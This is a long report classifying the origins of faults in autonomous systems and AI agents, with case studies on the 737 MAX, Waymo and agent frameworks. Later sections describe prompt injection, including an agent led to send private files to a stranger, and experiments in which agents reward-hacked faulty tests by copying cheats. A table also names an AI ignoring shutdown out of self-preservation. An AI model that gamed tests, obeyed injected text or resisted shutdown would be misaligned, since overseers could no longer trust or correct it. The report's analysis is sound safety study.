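Suppose the vehicle at the flush verge learned its rule from trips on streets with kerbs. A rise in the ground marks every road edge in those data, so the rule fits them perfectly. Testers who drew their test cases from the same trips would find nothing wrong. The fault is in the data, which include no flush verges, rather than in the code.

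A finite dataset cannot cover the practically unlimited situations on a public road. Kroll and Berzins therefore expect a trained system to perform worse in real use than in the laboratory, and they ask how anyone would know that a dataset had gone out of date. Designers can partly address these problems by setting limits on the trained component, so that they can claim that anything it does within them is safe. For example, conventional code could overrule any steering command that would take the vehicle off the mapped road. But such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to check, in this case that the map is right.

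### Integration faults

Components that work correctly on their own can still fail when combined. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Agno, a framework (a body of reusable code) for building AI agents. The framework and the language model's provider had different ways of streaming a response (sending it piece by piece), which caused the agent to run tools redundantly. This would be more serious if the tool made a payment than if it searched the web, where repetition wastes only a little time.

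Integration faults can be hard to locate. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems. In that study, failures often spanned several communicating components even when the repair changed a single file. An engineer who starts from the failure may see several modules misbehaving when only one is at fault.

*Assuring the Integration of Autonomy* (Allsopp, Calford and colleagues, 2021) presents a taxonomy of the faults that can result from adding AI components to existing systems or connecting AI components to one another. Allsopp and colleagues saw little guidance on how to do either. The taxonomy is meant to guide readers from each category of fault to suitable ways of reducing it, so it matters more that the faults in a category share a remedy than that they share a cause. The paper presents the taxonomy as a working version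 and discusses further work.

Other industries have outsiders check how parts fit together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of such audits, lists three conditions these industries apply: independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests run at the level where the fault occurs. AI systems can have comparable faults but mostly lack such audits. The third condition seems the most relevant to the Agno case, because the framework and the model could each have passed separate tests.

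### Faults that arrive with updates

An update to a system, or to other software it depends on, can break it. In another case from Shah and colleagues, OpenAI changed the software that other programs use to call its models, and the new version no longer supported a setting for time limits. AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, still used that setting, so agents' requests failed. AutoGen's developers had assumed that the setting was supported, which was true at the time but later became false.

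Changes made within a project can also cause failures. When the developers of CrewAI, another agent framework, changed how it sets up agents, components that relied on the old method stopped working. Systems that learn in service raise this problem continually. Wojton and Porter describe such learning as "really just online change" and conclude that testers would have to recertify these systems continuously.

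### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model in March 2019, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

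Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX feel like older 737s to its pilots, according to Fortune (2020). The MAX tended to pitch up, and MCAS countered this by pushing the nose down. The software activated based on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which it read from a single sensor. That sensor failed in both crashes.

In the terminology of faults, errors and failures, the fault was the decision to rely on one sensor, the error was a false angle inside the software, and the failure was the command to push the nose down. This can happen without a coding mistake, because software that correctly follows the rule "act on this sensor" will do the wrong thing whenever the sensor is wrong.

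The design also relied on pilots to step in. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds, Courthouse News reported, but Boeing's simulator data from 2012 showed that a test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the condition potentially catastrophic. In 2016 an engineer asked about repeated activations, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor, according to CBS News. The House committee that investigated the crashes also accused Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots, which would have made it hard for them to be a dependable backup.

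The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the 737 Max could return to service, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement and disengage, but it can't determine which reading is correct without a third sensor or some other evidence.

Under the scheme in the previous section, the weakness in MCAS comes from software design. The origin of the trigger depends on why each sensor failed, which could be wear, damage or a bad repair. The single label is still software design, because sensors sometimes fail in ordinary airline service and the designers of an airliner have to expect this. MCAS applied a fixed rule and made very few decisions, so it was closer to the kettle that switches itself off than to a self-driving car.

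### What goes wrong in AI agents

Examples don't show how common faults are. The most detailed count for AI agents is by Shah and colleagues, who searched GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, for AI agent projects that were active as of June 2025. They kept the 40 projects that had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 reported issues, were written in Python, and were really about agents.

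From these projects they gathered closed issues and accepted code changes that contained words associated with bugs. After some automatic filtering, a hand check of 68 items suggested that about a third were not faults at all. They included feature requests, problems that nobody could reproduce and users' own mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4.1, to remove such items, and 13,602 remained. They drew a random sample of 385, in which each type of project had the same share as in the whole. The size follows from the usual formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence:

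n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up to 385

Two of the researchers read the 385 items in batches of 25 and met after every batch to settle disagreements. They labelled the details of each case, grouped similar labels, and arranged the groups by the part of the agent involved. This produced 34 types of fault in 14 categories.

| Part of the agent | Faults | Categories, with number of faults |
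|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48), agent life cycle and state (38) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Input interpretation (59), memory management (8) |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Resource interaction (21), external access (19), tool invocation (11), system coordination (6), execution monitoring (5) |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72), failure handling (47), platform compatibility (15), user interface (13), documentation (8) |

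The largest category, dependencies and environment, covers missing packages, incompatible versions and failed installations. These problems affect most modern software and have little to do with reasoning. The next largest, input interpretation, is more typical of agents, because language models produce loosely structured text and the programs that receive it expect exact formats.

Shah and colleagues also sorted the cases by symptom and by root cause, with 12 categories of each. The most common symptoms were data and validation errors (80), errors that halted a running task (68) and unhandled exceptions (45). Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause (101, or 28.0%), followed by *dependency drift*, in which outside software changes and breaks the agent (79, or 21.9%). Difficulty keeping an agent's records consistent over many steps came third (51, or 14.1%). The printed counts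 total 370 faults, 352 symptoms and 361 causes, and the percentages use these totals instead of 385.

To see which symptoms point to which causes, they computed a measure called confidence:

confidence(X → Y) = (cases with both X and Y) / (cases with X)

Dependency drift was the cause of 26 of the 28 failed installations, a confidence of 0.93. Of the 24 cases in which an agent behaved abnormally, for example by repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role, 12 came from problems with the agent's state, a confidence of 0.50. The first result is nearly true by definition. The second is more useful because it gives an engineer a place to start looking when an agent misbehaves without an error message. As Shah and colleagues say, neither result establishes causation.

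The researchers tested the taxonomy by surveying 145 practitioners recruited from contributors to the selected projects and from online forums. Respondents rated how relevant each of the 34 types was in practice, with an average rating of 3.97 out of 5. Most gave a 4 or 5 to each type except defects in how a user interface displays information. In open comments, 122 respondents said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. Others described failures that it covers poorly, such as output in the right format but wrong for the task, agents that misread one another's messages, work that stalls while waiting for a person's approval, and agents that keep running after they have finished.

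The survey is decent evidence that these faults occur in practice, but weaker evidence that the categories are right, because people can recognise every fault on a list and still sort actual cases into different categories.

### Bugs in self-driving software

Chen and colleagues did comparable work on self-driving software. They started with 15,099 accepted code changes to Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, an open-source project. They kept 1,331 that fixed a bug and altered only one file (338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware). Two of the researchers labelled each fix independently and agreed closely. The table gives the shares for some of the 27 kinds of repair they identified; a fix could count under more than one kind.

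| What the repair changed | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Flow of data between functions | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Configuration and environment settings | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Integration between modules | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Outside libraries (dependencies) | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Interpretation of sensor data | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
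| Security | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Path planning faults are the most common overall, but only because of Autoware, which has a larger planning module and takes more contributions from outsiders. In Apollo, faults in the integration between modules are the most common. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that works with many models of car. The largest group, 31.48%, concerned the interface with different cars. The most common design fault seems to depend on what a project's developers are building, so there may be no general answer for autonomous systems.

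Chen and colleagues probably undercount integration faults because they include only one-file fixes, and repairing the connection between two modules often requires changes to both. Dependency problems are far more prominent in Shah and colleagues' sample, but the percentages are not directly comparable because one study classifies repairs and the other classifies faults.

Neither study is a reliable measure of wrong goals or faults in trained components. Both count repairs and reports in code repositories, but developers usually can't correct a badly chosen goal or a gap in training data by editing code. Shah and colleagues have no category for wrong goals. They also removed users' mistakes from the data, so their results can't show what share of all agent failures comes from software design.

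### Vulnerabilities built in before release

Developers can also build in weaknesses that matter mainly when somebody exploits them. Four kinds exist before the system reaches its users. Hostile instructions hidden in content that an agent reads belong instead to the operating environment, and excessive permissions belong to system use.

The most ordinary vulnerabilities are flaws in the conventional software that autonomous systems run on. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of US research workshops, notes that these systems rely on open-source software and a deep supply chain that their developers can't control. The systems inherit the vulnerabilities of these components and may gain new ones when developers combine them. A drone whose operating system fails to check the length of an input has the same flaw as the fingerd program of 1988, whatever its navigation software does.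 Security repairs make up a small share of Chen and colleagues' data, which could mean that such flaws are rare or that few people were looking for them.

A component that lacks authentication accepts commands or data without checking who sent them. The CAN bus, the network that carries messages between a car's computers, has no built-in check on the sender. Its designers could reasonably assume that only the car's own parts would be connected. That assumption fails when a manufacturer adds a component with an internet connection, because an intruder who takes over that component may be able to send messages that the brakes or steering will act on. This is also an integration fault, since each part works as its designers intended. A broken component that floods the network with false messages could cause similar problems without an attacker.

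In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from. Wojton and Porter's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Tay learned these after its release, but an attacker can also corrupt data before training, which may be harder to detect. If the data imply the specification, as Kroll and Berzins argue, then a model trained on poisoned data meets its specification, and testers who compare it with the same data will find no discrepancy. They would need separate data from a source they trust, or a clear idea of behaviour that should never occur. Biased data can produce the same wrong behaviour without anyone intending it.

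A compromised supplier can insert a flaw into a component that many developers then install. The idea is old; Landwehr and colleagues' collection of flaws includes a compiler that secretly added a way past Unix's password check. But a typical system may now take in more outside software, and more often. The 79 cases of dependency drift in Shah and colleagues' sample show that changes made elsewhere regularly reach agents and alter what they do. These cases were not attacks, but a malicious change could arrive the same way. Developers can reduce both risks by specifying the exact versions they use and testing new ones before adopting them, although this also delays security repairs. Makers of medical devices go further and audit their suppliers, a practice that *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* contrasts with the lack of comparable audits in AI.

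### Does autonomy create new kinds of fault?

Most of the faults described so far could occur in any complicated software. Atkinson claims that autonomous systems also have "novel fault modes that are not seen in other types of automation", and that attackers may be able to induce them. An autonomous system must keep deciding what to do next. Finding the best option can take exponentially more computing as the problem grows, so with limited time and information, the system has to settle for one that is good enough. Atkinson conjectures that this struggle for computing resources is a principal source of the new faults.

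One way to test the claim is to look for counterparts in ordinary software. The table's first two columns come from Atkinson's paper, and the third is added for comparison.

| Proposed fault | What happens | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder of attention | New events divert computing time from the task | A web server too busy with junk requests to serve its users |
| Failure to retract a belief | The system keeps a conclusion that new information contradicts | The driving program that kept stale perception data |
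| Indifference | The system drops a person's goal as unimportant | A scheduler that never gets round to low-priority jobs |
| Emergent behaviour | Many agents together produce an effect that none of them produces alone | Traffic jams among human drivers |
| Ignored shutdown | A goal of self-preservation outranks the command to stop | An AutoGen agent that kept running because of faulty stopping logic |
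| Compromised intent | The system breaks an unstated rule to reach its goal | Planning software that exploits a gap in its objective |

The first four are familiar. Traffic jams are Atkinson's own example of harmful emergent behaviour, and they are much older than autonomous machines.

The two cases of ignored shutdown match less closely. The AutoGen agent failed to stop because of a defect in the code for ending a run, which a programmer could find and correct. In Atkinson's scenario, the stopping code works, but the system gives another goal priority over the command. Correcting one line would not help, because the same conflict could arise in another situation.

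Compromised intent and the Tetris program are probably the best evidence that autonomous systems bring new kinds of unintended behaviour. A kettle can't find a loophole, because it doesn't search for ways to achieve a goal. But software can find loopholes without being autonomous. Companies have used mathematical optimisation to plan routes and rosters for decades, and Kroll and Berzins' point about objective functions applies there too. If an optimiser saves money by giving one driver every night shift, a manager can notice and add a rule, whereas an autonomous system may carry out its plan before anybody has read it.

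Atkinson's claim looks too strong as stated. A weaker version seems right, which is that autonomy produces mostly familiar classes of fault, but through decisions that nobody wrote, making the faults harder to predict from the code and harder to repair. Shah and colleagues argue that agents' failures differ fundamentally from those of traditional software, but their data don't settle the matter. Their largest category is dependency problems, and only 24 of the 352 symptoms were abnormal behaviour by an agent, though code repositories would tend to miss the faults that Atkinson has in mind. Some of the practitioners' comments describe something closer to those faults, such as the report that a correctly formatted message can change another agent's goal.

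Under the weaker version, Atkinson's list doesn't need a class of its own. Goal conflicts fit under wrong or incomplete goals, and most of the rest fit under coding or integration faults. Security engineers can still use the list to check whether an outsider could cause each problem on it. An outsider could probably cause disorders of attention, since anyone who can create events that a system must notice can take up some of its computing time.

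## Which come from the operating environment?

The operating environment is everything outside a system except its operators, users and owners. It includes weather, roads, power supplies, other machines and the text that an AI agent reads. The environment usually triggers failures by exposing a weakness in the system. Accidental triggers include conditions the designers excluded, rare combinations of conditions they allowed, failed infrastructure and the behaviour of other agents, all of which attackers can imitate.

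### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

A car can behave dangerously when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers cars that have no hardware failures or software faults but misread their surroundings, or respond to them in a way that nobody thought through. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers those failures and faults.

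ISO calls this kind of weakness a *functional insufficiency*, which can be a gap in the specification or a technical limit. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such failures, gives the example of an object detector that misses too many obstacles. A *triggering condition* is the condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency, such as the flush verge where the vehicle leaves the road. In that case, the insufficiency is a gap in the specification if nobody considered edges without a rise, and a technical limit if the lidar can't measure such a small drop. Separating the condition from the insufficiency helps engineers see that they can either improve the car or keep it away from the verge.

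When the condition activates an insufficiency in one part of the car, that part produces a bad output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, either alone or together with bad outputs from other parts. In ISO's example, a car has a driver-assistance feature for highways and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The feature causes harm only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another stops the camera from noticing an inattentive driver, and the driver is actually inattentive. Bishop similarly breaks a security flaw into conditions that must all hold.

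*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the ISO standard's definitions are circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but defines both in terms of hazardous behaviour. Engineers therefore need another way to decide which behaviour is hazardous before they can use the terms. The standard partly allows for this by letting them call a weakness a "potential" insufficiency until they know whether it can contribute to a hazard.

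ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Mud on a stop sign would come under ISO 21448 and an attacker's sticker under ISO/SAE 21434, even if both exposed the same weakness in the same model. The division suits specialists, but a team using only one standard could miss many of the triggers for a weakness it already knew about.

### Conditions outside the operational design domain

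An operational design domain is useful only if something keeps the system inside it. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers have often left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits unless somebody else does. It should not start a trip in excluded conditions, and it needs an acceptably safe response if such conditions arise on the way.

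On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026), the recall filing, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This removed the trigger without fixing the weakness, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco in November and caused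 traffic jams. The April restrictions may not have applied to these streets, because they concerned faster roads.

ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service the following Monday, before storms arrived. In practice, then, people may use weather forecasts to keep a car within its operational design domain, rather than relying only on the car's own sensors.

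The flood also shows how much a label depends on the operating conditions designers state. Before 20 April, Waymo's approved conditions apparently included the flooded road, so the label under this scheme would be software design. If a car had met the same flood a day later and behaved in the same way, the label would have been operating environment.

### Rare combinations inside the domain

Roadworks are common on freeways, and Waymo had approved its cars for freeway driving. On 18 May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. The second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

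If the priorities were wrong, neither cones nor another hazard would necessarily cause trouble alone. The error would appear only when the software had to choose between them. Testers struggle to find such cases because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Suppose a road scene has ten features, such as light, road surface and traffic, and each can take five values:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

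A team that started from one ordinary scene and varied one feature at a time would test only 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 of the possible scenes, and would never test two unusual features together. A combination that one driver might meet once in a lifetime could occur every week across a large fleet.

Waymo had updated the software in all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down if they might be in one. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said the incidents near that site involved no injuries or collisions.

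According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 works by reducing the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They note that this method assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Waymo's trouble with roadworks is some evidence against that assumption, since the company knew of the general problem by April and its cars were still entering closures months later.

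### Failed infrastructure

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic light, which their software treats as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. At around 5 pm these requests began to far exceed their usual number, and the answers took longer. Some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

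Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, almost two per car. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and it does not give a separate figure for stops caused by dark traffic lights.

A small shortage of remote workers is enough to produce long delays. If cars send λ requests a minute and workers answer μ, the number of cars waiting after t minutes is:

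backlog = (λ − μ) × t, when λ is greater than μ

If cars made 12 requests a minute and received 10 answers (both figures are invented), 60 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car would wait about six minutes. No backlog would build up if requests stayed below 10 a minute. That may be why, in Waymo's words, the procedure "was effective during smaller outages".

Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Workers might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars at a city hearing the following March. Waymo said it knew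 of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves.

The power cut was unusual, but Koopman and Widen had already asked what would happen if a disaster cut power to traffic signals. They had also described an earlier mass stranding, attributed to a mobile phone network overloaded by a concert. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation.

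The trigger came from the operating environment, but the weakness is harder to classify because it involves both software design (the confirmation procedure) and system use (the number of people available to answer). Waymo designs and operates the cars, so an analyst should probably record both design and use as origins.

### Emergent behaviour or bad design?

An effect is emergent only if no agent would produce it alone. One test is to give a single agent the same instructions and see whether it still misbehaves. A lone robotaxi would also have waited for a slow answer, so the waiting came from the design. The gridlock was partly emergent, because it takes several robotaxis to block one another. It was also partly bad design, and calling it emergent does not excuse the people who built the system, because they could have anticipated that many cars would need help at once.

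Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made this kind of comparison with AI agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered them, fixing the design and main analysis in advance. An agent here is one session of a language model, and the total counts a session once for each round it worked. The experiments covered six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna.

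Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly by failing the faulty test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

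The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With an accepted cheat, but a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
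| With a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% in the first round to one sentence in the team's instructions rather than to teamwork. The sentence told agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore came mostly from bad instructions, and a developer could have found the problem by testing one agent.

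The spread of cheating depended on other agents' work. The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would have both more cheats in their records and more cheating afterwards. A later experiment avoided this bias by placing a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when it contained one. The corresponding figures were 9% and 86% for gpt-4.1, and 17% and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

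Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why a note reversing the acceptance reduced copying. The record may also give them a working method, which would explain why many agents copied cheats they knew a reviewer had rejected. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

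Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so they provide little evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

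As with a faulty tool server, the origin depends on where the system's boundary lies. For a single agent, its teammates' code is part of the environment, but for a company that runs the whole team, the failure comes from software design.

### Hostile versions of the same triggers

The table pairs each accidental trigger with an attack that can exploit a similar weakness.

| Accidental trigger | Hostile counterpart | Shared effect |
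|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails or drifts | False navigation signals | The system has the wrong position |
| Ice, glare or heavy rain beyond the stated conditions | Manipulated sensor input | A sensor reports things that aren't there, or misses things that are |
| A rare combination of ordinary objects | Adversarial images | A model misreads a scene that a person would understand |
| Another agent's misleading work | Instructions hidden in content | An agent takes what it reads as guidance |

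Accidents and attacks differ mainly in how the trigger comes about. A good safety record is weak evidence of security because it reflects how rarely ordinary conditions produce the trigger by chance, whereas an attacker can search for it. If one scene in ten million makes a model fail, a car might drive for years without meeting it, but an attacker with a copy of the model might find it quickly on a computer.

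A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in a signal's arrival time changes the estimated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*). Tunnels can also block the signals, and tall buildings can reflect them and distort their timing.

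Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing, because a receiver with no signal can report that it has lost its position. A spoofed receiver may instead report a precise but false position, so a drone could cross a border while its software shows that it has not. Designers can make the system check its reported position against motion sensors, cameras and maps, and reject sudden jumps. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to detect, because each small change looks plausible.

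The survey *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks that manipulate sensor input. In one, researchers used lasers to make a car's lidar detect objects that did not exist, aiming to make the car freeze or brake suddenly. In another, a laser produced a coloured stripe in a camera's image, and the model misread the colour of a traffic light. Because these attacks give the model false data, retraining it on more ordinary road scenes would probably not help much.

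**Adversarial images.** An attacker can instead change the scene in front of the sensor. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often in ways people would overlook. The survey includes a billboard pattern that made a model predict the wrong steering angle, dirt-like marks on the road that led a car out of its lane, and a traffic cone shaped to look broken, which neither the camera nor the lidar detected.

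**Instructions hidden in content.** Language models receive both the user's request and any web page or email they are reading as text, and they can't reliably tell instructions from content they should only process. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions into content that an agent is likely to read. An agent asked to summarise a web page might instead follow a command on the page and send private files to a stranger. The damage depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

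Prompt injection can also happen by accident. An agent asked to summarise an old project note might find the line "delete the test database when finished" and do so, although the writer was addressing a colleague years earlier. Deliberate attacks rely on the same weakness, which is that the agent can fail to distinguish its user's instructions from text in the material it reads.

Vaid's experiments suggest that content can misdirect agents without including a command. The shared record contained only code and labels, yet it led agents to break an explicit rule in their instructions. A filter for suspicious commands would have found nothing in it. An attacker who got a bad example accepted into a team's shared files might therefore influence every agent that read them.

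### How attacks on whole vehicles have been classified

Many studies of adversarial examples test a model by itself, usually on a fixed set of images. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for studies that showed what happened to the vehicle. Their search for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024 found 9,748. They filtered these by journal and conference, title and abstract, and followed citations, which left 50 papers to read in full. Only 21 of these attacked a deep learning model and reported a failure of the whole vehicle.

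They classified each paper in 12 ways, which fall roughly into four groups:

| What the categories record | Categories |
|---|---|
| The target | Type of vehicle, model, driving system, object that the attacker alters |
| The attacker | Capabilities, knowledge of the model and system |
| The method | Required scenario, poisoning or evasion, how specific the attack and error are, whether the attacker wants a particular failure |
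| The result | Error in the model, failure of the vehicle |

*Evasion*, unlike data poisoning, changes the input to a trained model. The last group is the most useful for this report because it records the model's error separately from the vehicle's failure. At least two people classified each paper. They had major disagreements on 9% of the entries, at first mostly over the attacker's knowledge.

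Eighteen of the papers concerned cars and three concerned drones. Most attacks targeted perception, and most took place in simulators. More than half of the papers assumed an outsider who could only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors, but most of the attacks also required full access to the driving model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider such access unrealistic unless the model leaks or the attacker can build a close substitute.

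None of the papers reports an attack on the models that vehicles use to locate themselves, so the survey provides no evidence about false navigation signals. It also leaves out attacks that make a sensor malfunction without involving a deep learning model. The taxonomy therefore covers only part of the threat to a vehicle, and it includes few papers on drones, which is a particular gap for military use.

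An attack called SlowTrack slowed a car's perception by filling its view with false objects, and caused crashes with a reported success rate of 95%. But it required direct access to the images entering the model, which a person at the roadside would not have. The search also ended almost three years ago, so reported success rates may not apply to current vehicles.

Vaid's networks provide a more recent measurement against a whole system, if the planted cheater stands for an agent that an attacker controls. With one such agent in 256, 30% of the others cheated within a few rounds. The figure was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the effect did not last.

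The planted agent may not have caused all of that cheating. Every network contained one, so there was no network without one for comparison. The networks also contained 64 honest agents whose correct code kept failing, and some agents may have cheated because honest work did not pass. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

### Why a model's error may not become a system failure

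A model's mistake, like any other error, does not always cause a failure. It may concern something irrelevant, such as a parked car on a side street that the vehicle never enters. A second sensor can correct some mistakes, but not one like the cone that fooled both camera and lidar. The vehicle may also have time to recover.

Timing depends partly on the vehicle's physical properties. One paper in the survey found that existing attacks for hiding objects often failed to affect the vehicle because their designers had ignored properties such as braking limits and sensor positions. SysAdv, an attack that accounts for these properties, raised the success rate by about 70%.

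Suppose an attack hides a stop sign until the car is 10 metres away. The distance a car needs to stop, ignoring any delay before it brakes, is:

d = v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) needs 8.6 metres and stops in time. At twice the speed it needs 34.6 metres and runs past the sign. The model makes the same error in both cases, but only the faster car fails.

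Many errors are also brief. A camera may take ten or more images a second, and tracking software can keep track of an object through a few images in which the detector misses it. But misses are not independent, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in poor light is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next image. A successful attack would make the misses even more consistent. Calculations that assume independence can therefore greatly underestimate the risk. For a detector that misses a pedestrian half the time, they would put the chance of ten misses in a row at 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

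The whole system can also fail when the model is right. In the April flood, Waymo's car detected the water but drove on, so a test of water detection alone would have missed the problem.

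## Which come from how the system is used?

System use covers the tasks that operators, users and owners set, the settings and permissions they choose, and how they supervise the system, including anything they neglect to do. Some of this behaviour is reckless, but much of it is ordinary use by people who have slightly misunderstood the system. Most of the resulting failures also involve a software weakness, so people often disagree about whom to blame.

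### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people interact with automation into four categories. *Use* means choosing to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for a long cruise and takes over for the landing. Trust, workload and risk influence this choice, but it is hard to predict because people differ so much.

*Misuse* here means relying on automation too much, although people who write about AI often use the word for deliberate harm. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a classic case, the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The cable to the ship's satellite navigation antenna frayed, and the system switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide. The officers kept steering by the map display, and the ship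 ran aground off Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

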